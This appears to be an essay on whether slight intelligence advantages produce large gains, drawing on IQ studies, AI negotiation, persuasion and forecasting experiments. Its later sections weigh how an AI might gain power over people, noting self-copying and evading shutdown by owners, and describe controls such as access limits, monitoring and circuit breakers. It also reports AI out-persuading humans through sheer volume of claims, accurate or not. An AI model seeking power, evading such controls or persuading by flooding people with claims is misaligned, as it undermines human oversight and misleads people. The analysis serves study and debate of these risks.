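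The worst mistakes became rare well below the top of the range. The agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in the weakest group of models, one side still accepted such a contract in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent in the middle group and zero in the top group, so improvement beyond the middle group could prevent few further losses of this kind. Most of the failures came from two older models that do not reason at length before answering.

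Project Deal and the GPT comparison both set a company's leading model against a much smaller one, and neither measured the gap on a common scale of ability. The nearest thing to a test of near-equals is a set of negotiations between three companies' top models, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Gemini took 79 per cent of the joint profit when it bought from Qwen, and Qwen took 61 per cent when it bought from Gemini. That 18-point difference is about as large as the 17-point difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

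Liang and Xu attribute the differences between companies more to bargaining style than to capability. Gemini opened with aggressive demands, while Qwen was a soft seller even though its top model is highly capable. Three models are too few to separate style from ability, but the result is a reason not to treat a lopsided deal as proof that the winner is more intelligent.

Patience mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent's instructions stated how much of a deal's value it would lose for each round of delay, and both sides knew both figures. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers took about 67 per cent of the profit when the seller was the impatient side and about 26 per cent when the buyer was. An agent under pressure to settle can therefore do badly against a less capable one that can wait. Whoever writes the instructions can make an agent more patient without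 giving anything up, but in a real market the other side could not be sure the patience was genuine.

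## Whether more ability keeps paying among the ablest people

Many people believe the threshold hypothesis, which holds that intelligence stops helping beyond a certain level. Its supporters most often put that level at an IQ of 120, according to Stewart-Williams in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. If they are right, a slight edge in intelligence among the ablest people brings no better results, and the claim that small differences in ability produce large differences in outcome fails for the one population in which researchers have measured both well.

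*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the hypothesis by comparing ability measured in youth with later education, work, health and social life among 48,558 people from four long-running, representative studies in the United States and Britain. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. Where ability was related to an outcome, the relation was close to a straight line, and nearly all departures from that line were too small to matter in practice. Clearer Thinking also found mostly negligible differences when it compared low, average and high IQ groups in a separate sample.

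Whether the line relating IQ to outcomes is straight depends on the unit of measurement, and IQ points are equal only by convention. A threshold above which more ability makes no difference is easier to test, because a flat stretch of the line stays flat however we rescale the scores.

About 9 per cent of people have an IQ above 120, so roughly 4,400 of Brown and colleagues' participants were probably above the supposed threshold. That is enough to make a general threshold at 120 very unlikely. But fewer than 500, spread over four studies, would have been in the top 1 per cent, which is too few to show much about rare achievements such as patents.

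### Quarters of the top one per cent

Ordinary school tests can't distinguish between very able children, because most of them score near the maximum. The psychologist Julian Stanley, who founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, solved this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, explain that a mathematics score of 390 out of 800 put a child in about the top 1 per cent for that age. A score of 500 was in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

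In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. Over 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a publication, a patent or a high income. Even the bottom quarter was far ahead of the general population. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops making a difference. They think earlier researchers saw one because their tests were too easy, their samples too small, their outcomes too common or their follow-ups too short.

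The study's top quarter is much more select than the top quarter of everyone in the top 1 per cent. One of its three cohorts recruited 501 people at the 1-in-10,000 level, whereas a random sample of 2,300 people from the top 1 per cent would include about 23 at that level. Quarters of a random sample would probably differ less.

The differences in ability within this group are also sizeable. On the bell curve that test makers use for IQ, the cut-offs for the top 1 in 200 and the top 1 in 10,000 are about 139 and 156, a wider gap than between 100 and 115. Thirty per cent of the participants above the lower cut-off earned a doctorate, compared with 50 per cent of those above the higher one.

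Lubinski and Benbow also report later results for two samples at the 1-in-10,000 level, one from Stanley's study and one from a similar talent search at Duke University.

| Outcome | Stanley's study (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |

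About 1 per cent of the general population has a patent, compared with 15 per cent of the sample from Stanley's study. The odds of having one were therefore about 17 times as high in the sample (15 to 85, against 1 to 99), but predicting a patent for every person in it would still have been wrong 85 per cent of the time.

The figures for tenure suggest an even smaller gain from extreme ability. In two of the study's top-1-per-cent cohorts, 4.1 per cent of people had tenure at a major research university, according to the abstract quoted in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). People at the 1-in-10,000 level were nearly twice as likely to have it in one sample, but hardly more likely in the other. The comparison puts the more select groups at some disadvantage, since researchers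 followed them for about three decades and the others for about four.

Early scores may also reflect other advantages. Children took the SAT only if they did well on a school test and then accepted an invitation, so ambitious families are probably more common in the sample than in the top 1 per cent as a whole. The talent searches also led to fast summer courses, in which students with 500 points could cover a full high-school course in three weeks and those with 700 could cover at least twice as much. Some of the students' later success may therefore come from the extra teaching.

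Elite degrees don't explain the whole difference. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* reports on 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent and compares only those with the same level of degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people who had scored higher by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow say the pattern was similar when researchers also accounted for the calibre of the university.

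The effect of interest is harder to separate from that of ability, because a patent marks success in engineering but not in law. More of the study's mathematically able men than women went into mathematics and science. The women earned advanced degrees at a similar rate and reached high positions in fields such as law, medicine and administration, so counting patents would understate their success.

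The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. In the late 1970s Stanley's team gave 563 of the participants tests of spatial ability in addition to the SAT. Those who later held patents had tended to be stronger spatially than verbally, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences had tended to be stronger verbally. The two SAT scores alone accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in which kind of creative work people produced, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18 per cent.

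### Olympiad contestants and inventors

Few contestants get a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it can separate teenagers whom most other tests would place together. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced former contestants into adulthood and found a link between their scores and their later research. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 120, since nearly everyone on a national team must be well beyond that level in mathematics.

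A high score might itself also help a career, by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they could not test this directly.

Agarwal and Gaule did find strong evidence that opportunity matters. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications than equally talented contestants from rich countries, and their work received 56 per cent fewer citations. Because the comparison holds talent equal, a difference in teenage mathematical skill can't explain this gap. Some contestants from poorer countries may have lacked a route into research, and others may have needed a better-paid job.

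Most Finnish men take an ability test during military service, so data from Finland cover a much broader group. Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched the test results to patent records. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites their finding that about 7 per cent of men with the highest visuospatial score were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. The share rose all the way up the scale.

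Top scorers were more than seven times as likely to invent something, but about 93 in 100 of them did not. The pattern also doesn't isolate the effect of ability. A man who is good at visual puzzles may be more likely to enjoy engineering, study it and work for a company that files patents. Each would raise his chance of becoming an inventor even if he were no better at inventing than his colleagues.

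### High earners in three countries

The main evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where military conscripts took an ability test. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19 and scored from 1 to 9. The researchers averaged their wages over 11 years centred on age 40, according to an extract in Wash Park Prophet (2023).

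Ability rose strongly with wages across most of the wage range. Above about €60,000 a year, ability levelled off at one standard deviation above average, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The top 1 per cent earned twice as much as the next 2 per cent, according to Linköping University (2023). Ability also levelled off, though less clearly, among the most prestigious occupations.

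Keuschnigg and colleagues started with successful people and asked how able they were, while Stanley and his successors started with able people and asked how successful they became. These questions can have different answers when luck strongly affects success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. The most able people succeed often anyway, so early luck helps them little. Moderately able people gain more from it, and there are so many of them that the lucky ones can outnumber the most able at the very top.

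Suppose a country has 100 brilliant people and 10,000 competent ones. Sixty of the brilliant people become rich and another 20 become very rich, while 180 of the competent people become rich and another 100 become very rich. Brilliant people make up 25 per cent of the rich but only 17 per cent of the very rich, so average ability is lower among the very rich than among the rich. Yet a brilliant person is still 20 times as likely as a competent one to become very rich.

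The plateau is therefore good evidence against judging people's intelligence by their salaries, but it doesn't show that extra intelligence is useless to the people who have it. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers think luck and family background probably play a large part in top wages.

Pay may also follow ability less closely than inventions do. Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, used Swedish ability scores to study the surge in financial salaries and found no sign that the talent of people in finance had improved, either on average or at the top. A bank employee's pay can rise because the bank has more money to share, much as a chief executive's can rise with the size of the company. Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, concludes that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through schooling.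 In Stanley's sample, however, patents and publications rose with early scores even among people with the same degree.

The plateau may not be typical, even for wages. Terviö repeated the analysis on about 336,000 Finnish men, using their earnings at the same ages. Below the top tenth of earners, his results were very similar to the Swedish ones. Above that, average ability rose more steeply instead of levelling off. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test percentile of about 60, those at the 90th averaged 68, and the top 1 per cent averaged 80.

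The coarseness of the test probably doesn't explain the Swedish result. The Finnish army also sorts scores into nine bands, and Terviö found nearly the same curve with those bands as with much finer scores. His data capped the wages of the highest earners, but that would tend to hide a rise in ability at the top rather than create one.

A larger study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, published in 2025 in the same journal as the Swedish paper, found the same steepening in Norway. It covered over 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes the study's finding that the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners. That is close to where the Swedish curve flattens. The studies therefore give similar estimates of top earners' ability and differ mainly on whether the very highest earners are more able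 than those just below them.

Nobody has explained the disagreement. Terviö suggests that the countries may divide income differently between wages and returns on capital, which would matter most for the rich. Swedish men who later earned a great deal may also have put less effort into the army's test. Persistent Ruminator, in *IQ & Income*, points out that ability still seems to rise with wages among Swedish men 20 years into their careers, and suggests that intelligence pays off late. A late payoff can't fully explain the disagreement, because the main Swedish and Finnish results both use earnings from ages 35 to 45.

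Even in Finland, men in the top 1 per cent on the ability test had wages in the top 1 per cent of all earners in only 11 per cent of the years Terviö examined. The army also gave conscripts a personality test, with 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the desire to lead. Average scores on that test rose with earnings in almost the same way as ability scores, and men who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.41. Some of the higher pay that goes with a high ability score may therefore be a reward for confidence or ambition.

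## Limits on what extra intelligence buys

Studies of talented people can't show how outcomes change with intelligence beyond the ablest person alive. Some writers expect diminishing returns above that level, meaning that each added unit of intelligence improves an outcome less than the one before when other inputs stay the same. If returns fall steeply just above the human range, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still achieve only slightly better outcomes.

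### Making a ball rounder

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in March 2026 that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He thinks people wrongly picture it as a quantity like height, which could always be greater. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since polishing a nearly round ball changes it very little. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes Chollet's posts in a July 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion.

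The argument depends on how close people are to the bound, which nobody has measured. Similarly, a perfect engine, which turns all its fuel's energy into work, would get only 11 per cent more work from the same fuel than an engine that is 90 per cent efficient, but a hundred times as much as one that is 1 per cent efficient.

Chollet accepts that individual people have not quite reached the limit of intelligence. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

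Chess shows that performance can have an upper limit that is still far above the best human's level. Even if perfect play is rated only about 3600, the best human would score about 2 per cent against a perfect player.

Smith had suggested something similar a year before his essay. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch. Smith suggested that people may already be close to the best possible performance at this kind of everyday judgement. Lunch is a weak example, though, because if most nearby restaurants are decent, a perfect recommendation is barely better than a good one, even if judgement could improve a lot elsewhere.

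### Scarce data and chaos

Smith's explanation for a ceiling is that intelligence extracts information from data, and any set of data contains only so much. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. With no other information, the best estimate of its chance of landing heads is about 60 per cent, with a typical error of about 5 percentage points. A more intelligent statistician can't do better with the same tosses, and halving the error takes another 300.

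Forecasting has a similar limit. One common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out. A forecaster who is 20 points off has an average penalty of 0.25, one who is 10 points off has 0.22, and a perfect one has 0.21. The first 10 points of improvement reduce the penalty by 0.03 and the next 10 by only 0.01. The remaining 0.21 is irreducible error, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

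Those last 10 points could still be worth a lot of money. If a market prices the event at 60 per cent, a trader who knows the true chance is 70 per cent can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average. Over many contracts, a tiny gain in accuracy can become a large profit, as long as other traders don't spot the mispricing first.

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring its current state grow rapidly. Suppose they double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once they are about a thousand times their original size. The forecast then lasts ten days, and measurements a thousand times as precise would add only ten more. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

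The writer Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones. It can still choose better which facts to collect. An agent may also control a system it can't predict. As a reader commented on Noahpinion, control often needs only quick, simple responses to deviations. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting next month's weather, though it doesn't need much intelligence for that.

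### The time experiments take

Collecting new facts takes time, and Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much of that time intelligence can save. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, and testing a share r of them would lead to progress. With probability b, the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks one at random. The chance that its next test is useful is therefore

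b + (1 − b)r.

Here b is the agent's intelligence, and every test takes the same time whatever b is. The table compares agents with b = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The last two columns assume that each test takes a month, that the agent needs ten useful tests, and that r stays constant.

| Useful share (r) | Chance per test, b = 0.1 | Chance per test, b = 0.9 | Speed-up | Months needed, b = 0.1 | Months needed, b = 0.9 |
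|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 | 53 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.901 | 8.3 | 92 | 11.1 |

As useful hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up approaches but can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. The more intelligent agent takes about the same time in every row, and even a perfect agent would need ten months. The lead grows only because the less intelligent agent wastes more and more months.

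Luuk's simulations show the same pattern. Raising an agent's intelligence from 0.1 to 0.9 made it 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. In two simulations that differed only in the share of useless hypotheses, this speed-up rose from 1.8 to 7.5 times, while the more intelligent agent's time rose only from 12 steps to 13. Raising intelligence from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 made the agent only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast.

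That small final gain follows from how the model is defined. Since b is a probability, it can't go above 1, and the formula limits the gain from raising b from 0.9 to 1.0 to about 11 per cent. The simulations therefore can't show that real intelligence levels off near some "superintelligent" value. Mistakes also do little harm in the model, because a bad choice wastes only one test. If a single bad choice ruined the project, an agent with b = 0.9 would get through ten choices 35 per cent of the time, while a perfect agent would always succeed.

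The model's main assumption is that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and nobody has any idea which. Someone who tests them one at a time needs about 512 tests on average. Someone who tests a mixture of drops from half the samples can rule out half of them at once, and by repeating this with the remaining samples needs only ten tests. Neither person is better at guessing which sample is infected, so both would have the same b in the model, but the second person finishes about 50 times as fast.

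A more intelligent researcher might also think of a hypothesis that isn't in the pool, or settle a question from existing data. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, as in mathematics, where AI has recently done very well.

However, some tests are hard to shorten. It takes five years to find out how many patients survive for five years after a treatment. A clever researcher may find an early sign that predicts survival, but someone has to wait to check that it does. Luuk's floor on total time therefore holds when progress depends on such tests. The ninefold ceiling is much less secure, because it disappears once intelligence can improve the tests.

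### Persuasion at machine speed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many important tasks have high irreducible error and that people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This prediction helps test how close people are to the limit.

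*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking to a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and done about eight hours of paid research.

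The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. None of the 275 people tested in these experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

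The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on the number of accurate ones, so the AI wasn't winning because it knew the facts better.

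Persuasion also showed diminishing returns, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims across the groups of humans and AI. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 raised the AI's persuasion by about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would require more than 100 claims in a single conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with 18 professional fundraisers. After each conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

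These results are strong evidence against the reason behind the prediction, since trained persuaders were clearly not close to the limit of what is possible in a text conversation. But they hardly test the prediction itself. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of £1, and they give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected on these grounds to an earlier test with a £20 bonus. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, so the experiment did not cover teams with tools.

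Most of the effect was also temporary. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new choice about giving.

### Forecasting world events

The closest test of the forecasting prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, when the prediction was new, and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

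The prediction has held so far, because AI has matched a team of trained humans but not surpassed it. They may be tied because both are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, or because AI is about to pass the human level and go much higher. The change from spring to summer was too small to show whether AI is still gaining.

AI has done better against weaker human opposition. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times notes that the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The result shows that AI can beat keen individual forecasters, which the prediction did not rule out.

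The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, but the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that these people worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Its paper *Not So Fast* also points out that one earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had been given (correlation 0.994). Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with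 the question. If that is right, a system could do well on those questions by copying the price, and its score would reveal little about its judgement.

Forecasters appear not to have reached the limit of what is possible. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could foresee events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, so ordinary forecasters had considerable room to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example of forecasters underestimating AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, but the blog reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

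Nobody has yet properly tested AI on forecasting many years ahead, or on predicting what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Being better at either could matter more than being better at predicting next month's news.

As with persuasion, AI's success at forecasting so far seems to depend heavily on speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. But AI can do a week's research in half an hour, and for one question it read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents.

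### Gains from resources, copies and speed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". According to eWeek, he also thinks a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

The two claims are compatible. If each extra unit of intelligence required ten times the resources and multiplied value by ten, value would rise in proportion to resources. For value to rise faster, each unit would have to multiply it by more than ten. A super-exponential rise would eventually do this, because each step multiplies value by more than the last.

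The steepness of the curve therefore comes partly from the choice of unit. If Altman measured intelligence by resources instead of their logarithm, the same gains in value would look much less dramatic. His testable claim is that value rises faster than spending. It would be false if each tenfold increase in spending brought less than a tenfold increase in value, even if the models kept getting more intelligent. Altman uses the claim to argue that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, and his company depends on that investment.

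Smith thinks AI could bring large gains even if Chollet is right about individual minds. His simplest reason is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but a company can run more AI agents whenever it can pay for more computers.

Copying also limits the value of a slight advantage in ability when agents can divide the work among themselves. If one agent does 1 per cent more work than another, the owner of the weaker agent can make up the difference by running 1 per cent more copies, which takes only slightly more computing power.

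Smith's next reason is that AI could speed up the spread of practical knowledge. The German company Zeiss makes exceptionally smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, and he argues that nobody can write down how it makes them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks known to different employees. In the essay, which Asia Times republished in full, he suggests that AI could record everything workers do, propose small improvements and learn from the results. He imagines companies improving any production process five times as fast as they do today. This would depend on handling a lot of data quickly, though Luuk's limit would still apply wherever each trial of a new process takes a long time.

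He also suggests that nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp but that software can use. His example is human language, which AI models write fluently although nobody has reduced it to simple rules. Smith credits this to a computer's memory rather than to greater intelligence. But if intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a machine that finds laws no group of people could find is more intelligent in a way that matters, and human science was not close to the ceiling.

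One reader of Noahpinion objected that AI hardware wears out and that adding more of any kind of capital eventually brings smaller returns. Someone who appears to be Smith replied that AI would still leave each worker with more machines in the long run, as industrialisation did. The same commenter also agreed with readers that the essay was speculative.

### Modest productivity growth

If AI were already bringing gains on this scale, they should be starting to appear in output per hour worked. In July 2026 Smith described productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing.

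Besides falling returns, Smith's essay includes another explanation, from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other kinds of friction. A factory can't use a better design until someone has approved it and built the machines. If thinking takes half of a project's time, making it instant only halves the total.

Narayanan and Kapoor stress how long people take to change the way they work. After Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained much from electricity only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

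They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey's estimated productivity gain was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5 per cent. People use AI much more now, but the calculation shows that a very capable system can have little effect on the economy if it is rarely used.

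Modest growth is weak evidence that intelligence has reached diminishing returns, because slow adoption would have the same effect, and so would AI that helps a great deal with some tasks while other steps hold up the work. If slow adoption and these bottlenecks are the main cause, productivity should speed up as companies reorganise and build, even if AI models stop improving. If most work is already close to the point where more intelligence can't improve it, growth should stay modest after AI has spread through the economy, except where companies gain from its speed or from running more copies.

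## From ability to dominance

Suppose one woman in a village of 200 is far more intelligent than her neighbours. Her intelligence alone gives her no power over them. She might work out how to keep grain dry through a wet year and build a granary, which would give her knowledge and a tool. To decide what happens to the village, she would also need enough followers, a way to coordinate them, and either the force to overcome resistance or an office that people accept, such as chief. Intelligence can help her get all of these. But her son could inherit the granary, the followers and the office, and have just as much power without any of her ability.

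The claim that anything slightly more intelligent than the most capable humans would come to dominate them leaves out most of these steps. Brock (2026) complains in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the comparison with gorillas gives listeners a picture of helplessness and little else. Anyone who uses it still has to explain what a machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who resist.

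In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Noah Smith (2026) describes how his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, and remarks that a tiger would have killed him. People keep pets that are weaker than they are, and he expects humanity to lose most of its control over its future once it lives beside something more intelligent. The tiger is a poor example of dominance, because although it can kill an unarmed person, people decide where tigers live and whether they survive.

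### Intelligence and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject drawings that place species along a line of intelligence. They doubt that anyone can measure intelligence across species on one scale, but their main objection is that power is what matters, and humans get theirs from technology. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology.

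Better brains can't explain the recent growth in human power, but technology gives power only to those who can invent or use it. A chimpanzee, for example, would gain nothing from a steelworks. AI is also an unusual technology because it can do some of the thinking that a person must do when using other tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. They don't think AI is more intelligent than such people in any useful sense. They accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. The persuasion experiments are evidence against their view of speed, since AI beat elite debaters largely by writing faster.

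Narayanan and Kapoor advise preventing capable systems from acquiring power. Engineers can give a program access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. They expect companies to adopt such controls because unreliable AI makes little business sense, but they admit that companies that make a person approve every action may lose to less careful rivals. Their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap in any argument about dominance.

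In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel separated intelligence from power in a different way, by looking at powerful people. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent, since physicists do not hold the most power. Patel attributes power mainly to authority and trust, which let one person direct the work of many. An American president, for example, has power because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate.

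The first half of this dilemma disappears if we define intelligence to exclude authority. A president who changes a country by signing an order is using the power of the office and would achieve far less without it. The second half remains and is good evidence that the most intelligent member of a society does not usually rule it.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone. However, prosperity also pays for the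 schooling and nutrition that raise test scores, which weakens the evidence from comparing countries.

### Why people may be a poor guide to machines

Several of Patel's readers replied that power can depend heavily on intelligence even if it also depends on charisma, ambition and luck. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Most serious candidates for high office are probably able enough to do the job, so other traits determine who is chosen.

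Comparisons within one society also leave out much of what could separate a machine from a person. The people being compared all think at roughly the same speed, live for decades rather than centuries, and can be in only one place at a time. A weak link between intelligence and power among them is little evidence about a mind that differs from them in all these ways.

Human geniuses also don't show how far intelligence can go. In a discussion on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, one participant argued that the level of the most intelligent humans reflects ordinary variation and the size of the population, not a limit on minds in general. Another objected that Einstein doesn't seem far beyond Aristotle, although the population had grown enormously. But if intelligence follows a bell curve, that growth should make only a small difference. The most intelligent of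 50 million people should be about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and the most intelligent of 8 billion about 6.3. The similarity between ancient and modern geniuses is therefore weak evidence of a limit.

Another of Patel's readers accepted that groups prevail over individuals but was not reassured, because a single AI can become a large group by copying itself. The copies can share memories and the numerical weights that store what they have learned.

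The copying argument is a strong reply to Patel because copying makes two of the hardest steps, gaining numbers and coordinating them, much easier. It gives less support to the claim that slight differences in intelligence produce large differences in outcome, since less able programs can copy themselves too. The copies would also need computers, whose owner could switch them off unless the copies had gained some authority or force.

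### Neanderthals and modern humans

Modern humans and Neanderthals are the closest case for testing whether a slight edge in intelligence leads to dominance. They shared an ancestor less than 500,000 years ago. According to National Geographic's *The last days of the Neanderthals*, archaeologists can't distinguish the two groups' cultures for much of our species' history. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) adds that their brains were essentially the same size. Yet modern humans reached Europe some 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals there disappeared within about 5,000 years.

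Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, showed how a difference in culture could have caused the extinction even if both species learned equally well. In their model, a larger population produces more innovations, and better tools let the same land feed more people. Because of this feedback, a population can settle in either of two stable states, small with little culture or large with a lot of it. Two equally able species can end up in different states through historical accident, and a small group with more culture can then displace a larger group with less.

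Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, use a simpler version that makes it easy to calculate how much of an advantage is enough. In their model, the Neanderthals in an area increase only while

N + bH < M.

Here N is the number of Neanderthals, H is the number of modern humans, and M is the number of Neanderthals the area could feed without modern humans. The overlap b is the share of the resources one Neanderthal needs that each modern human uses up. It would be 1 if both species ate the same food and needed the same shelters.

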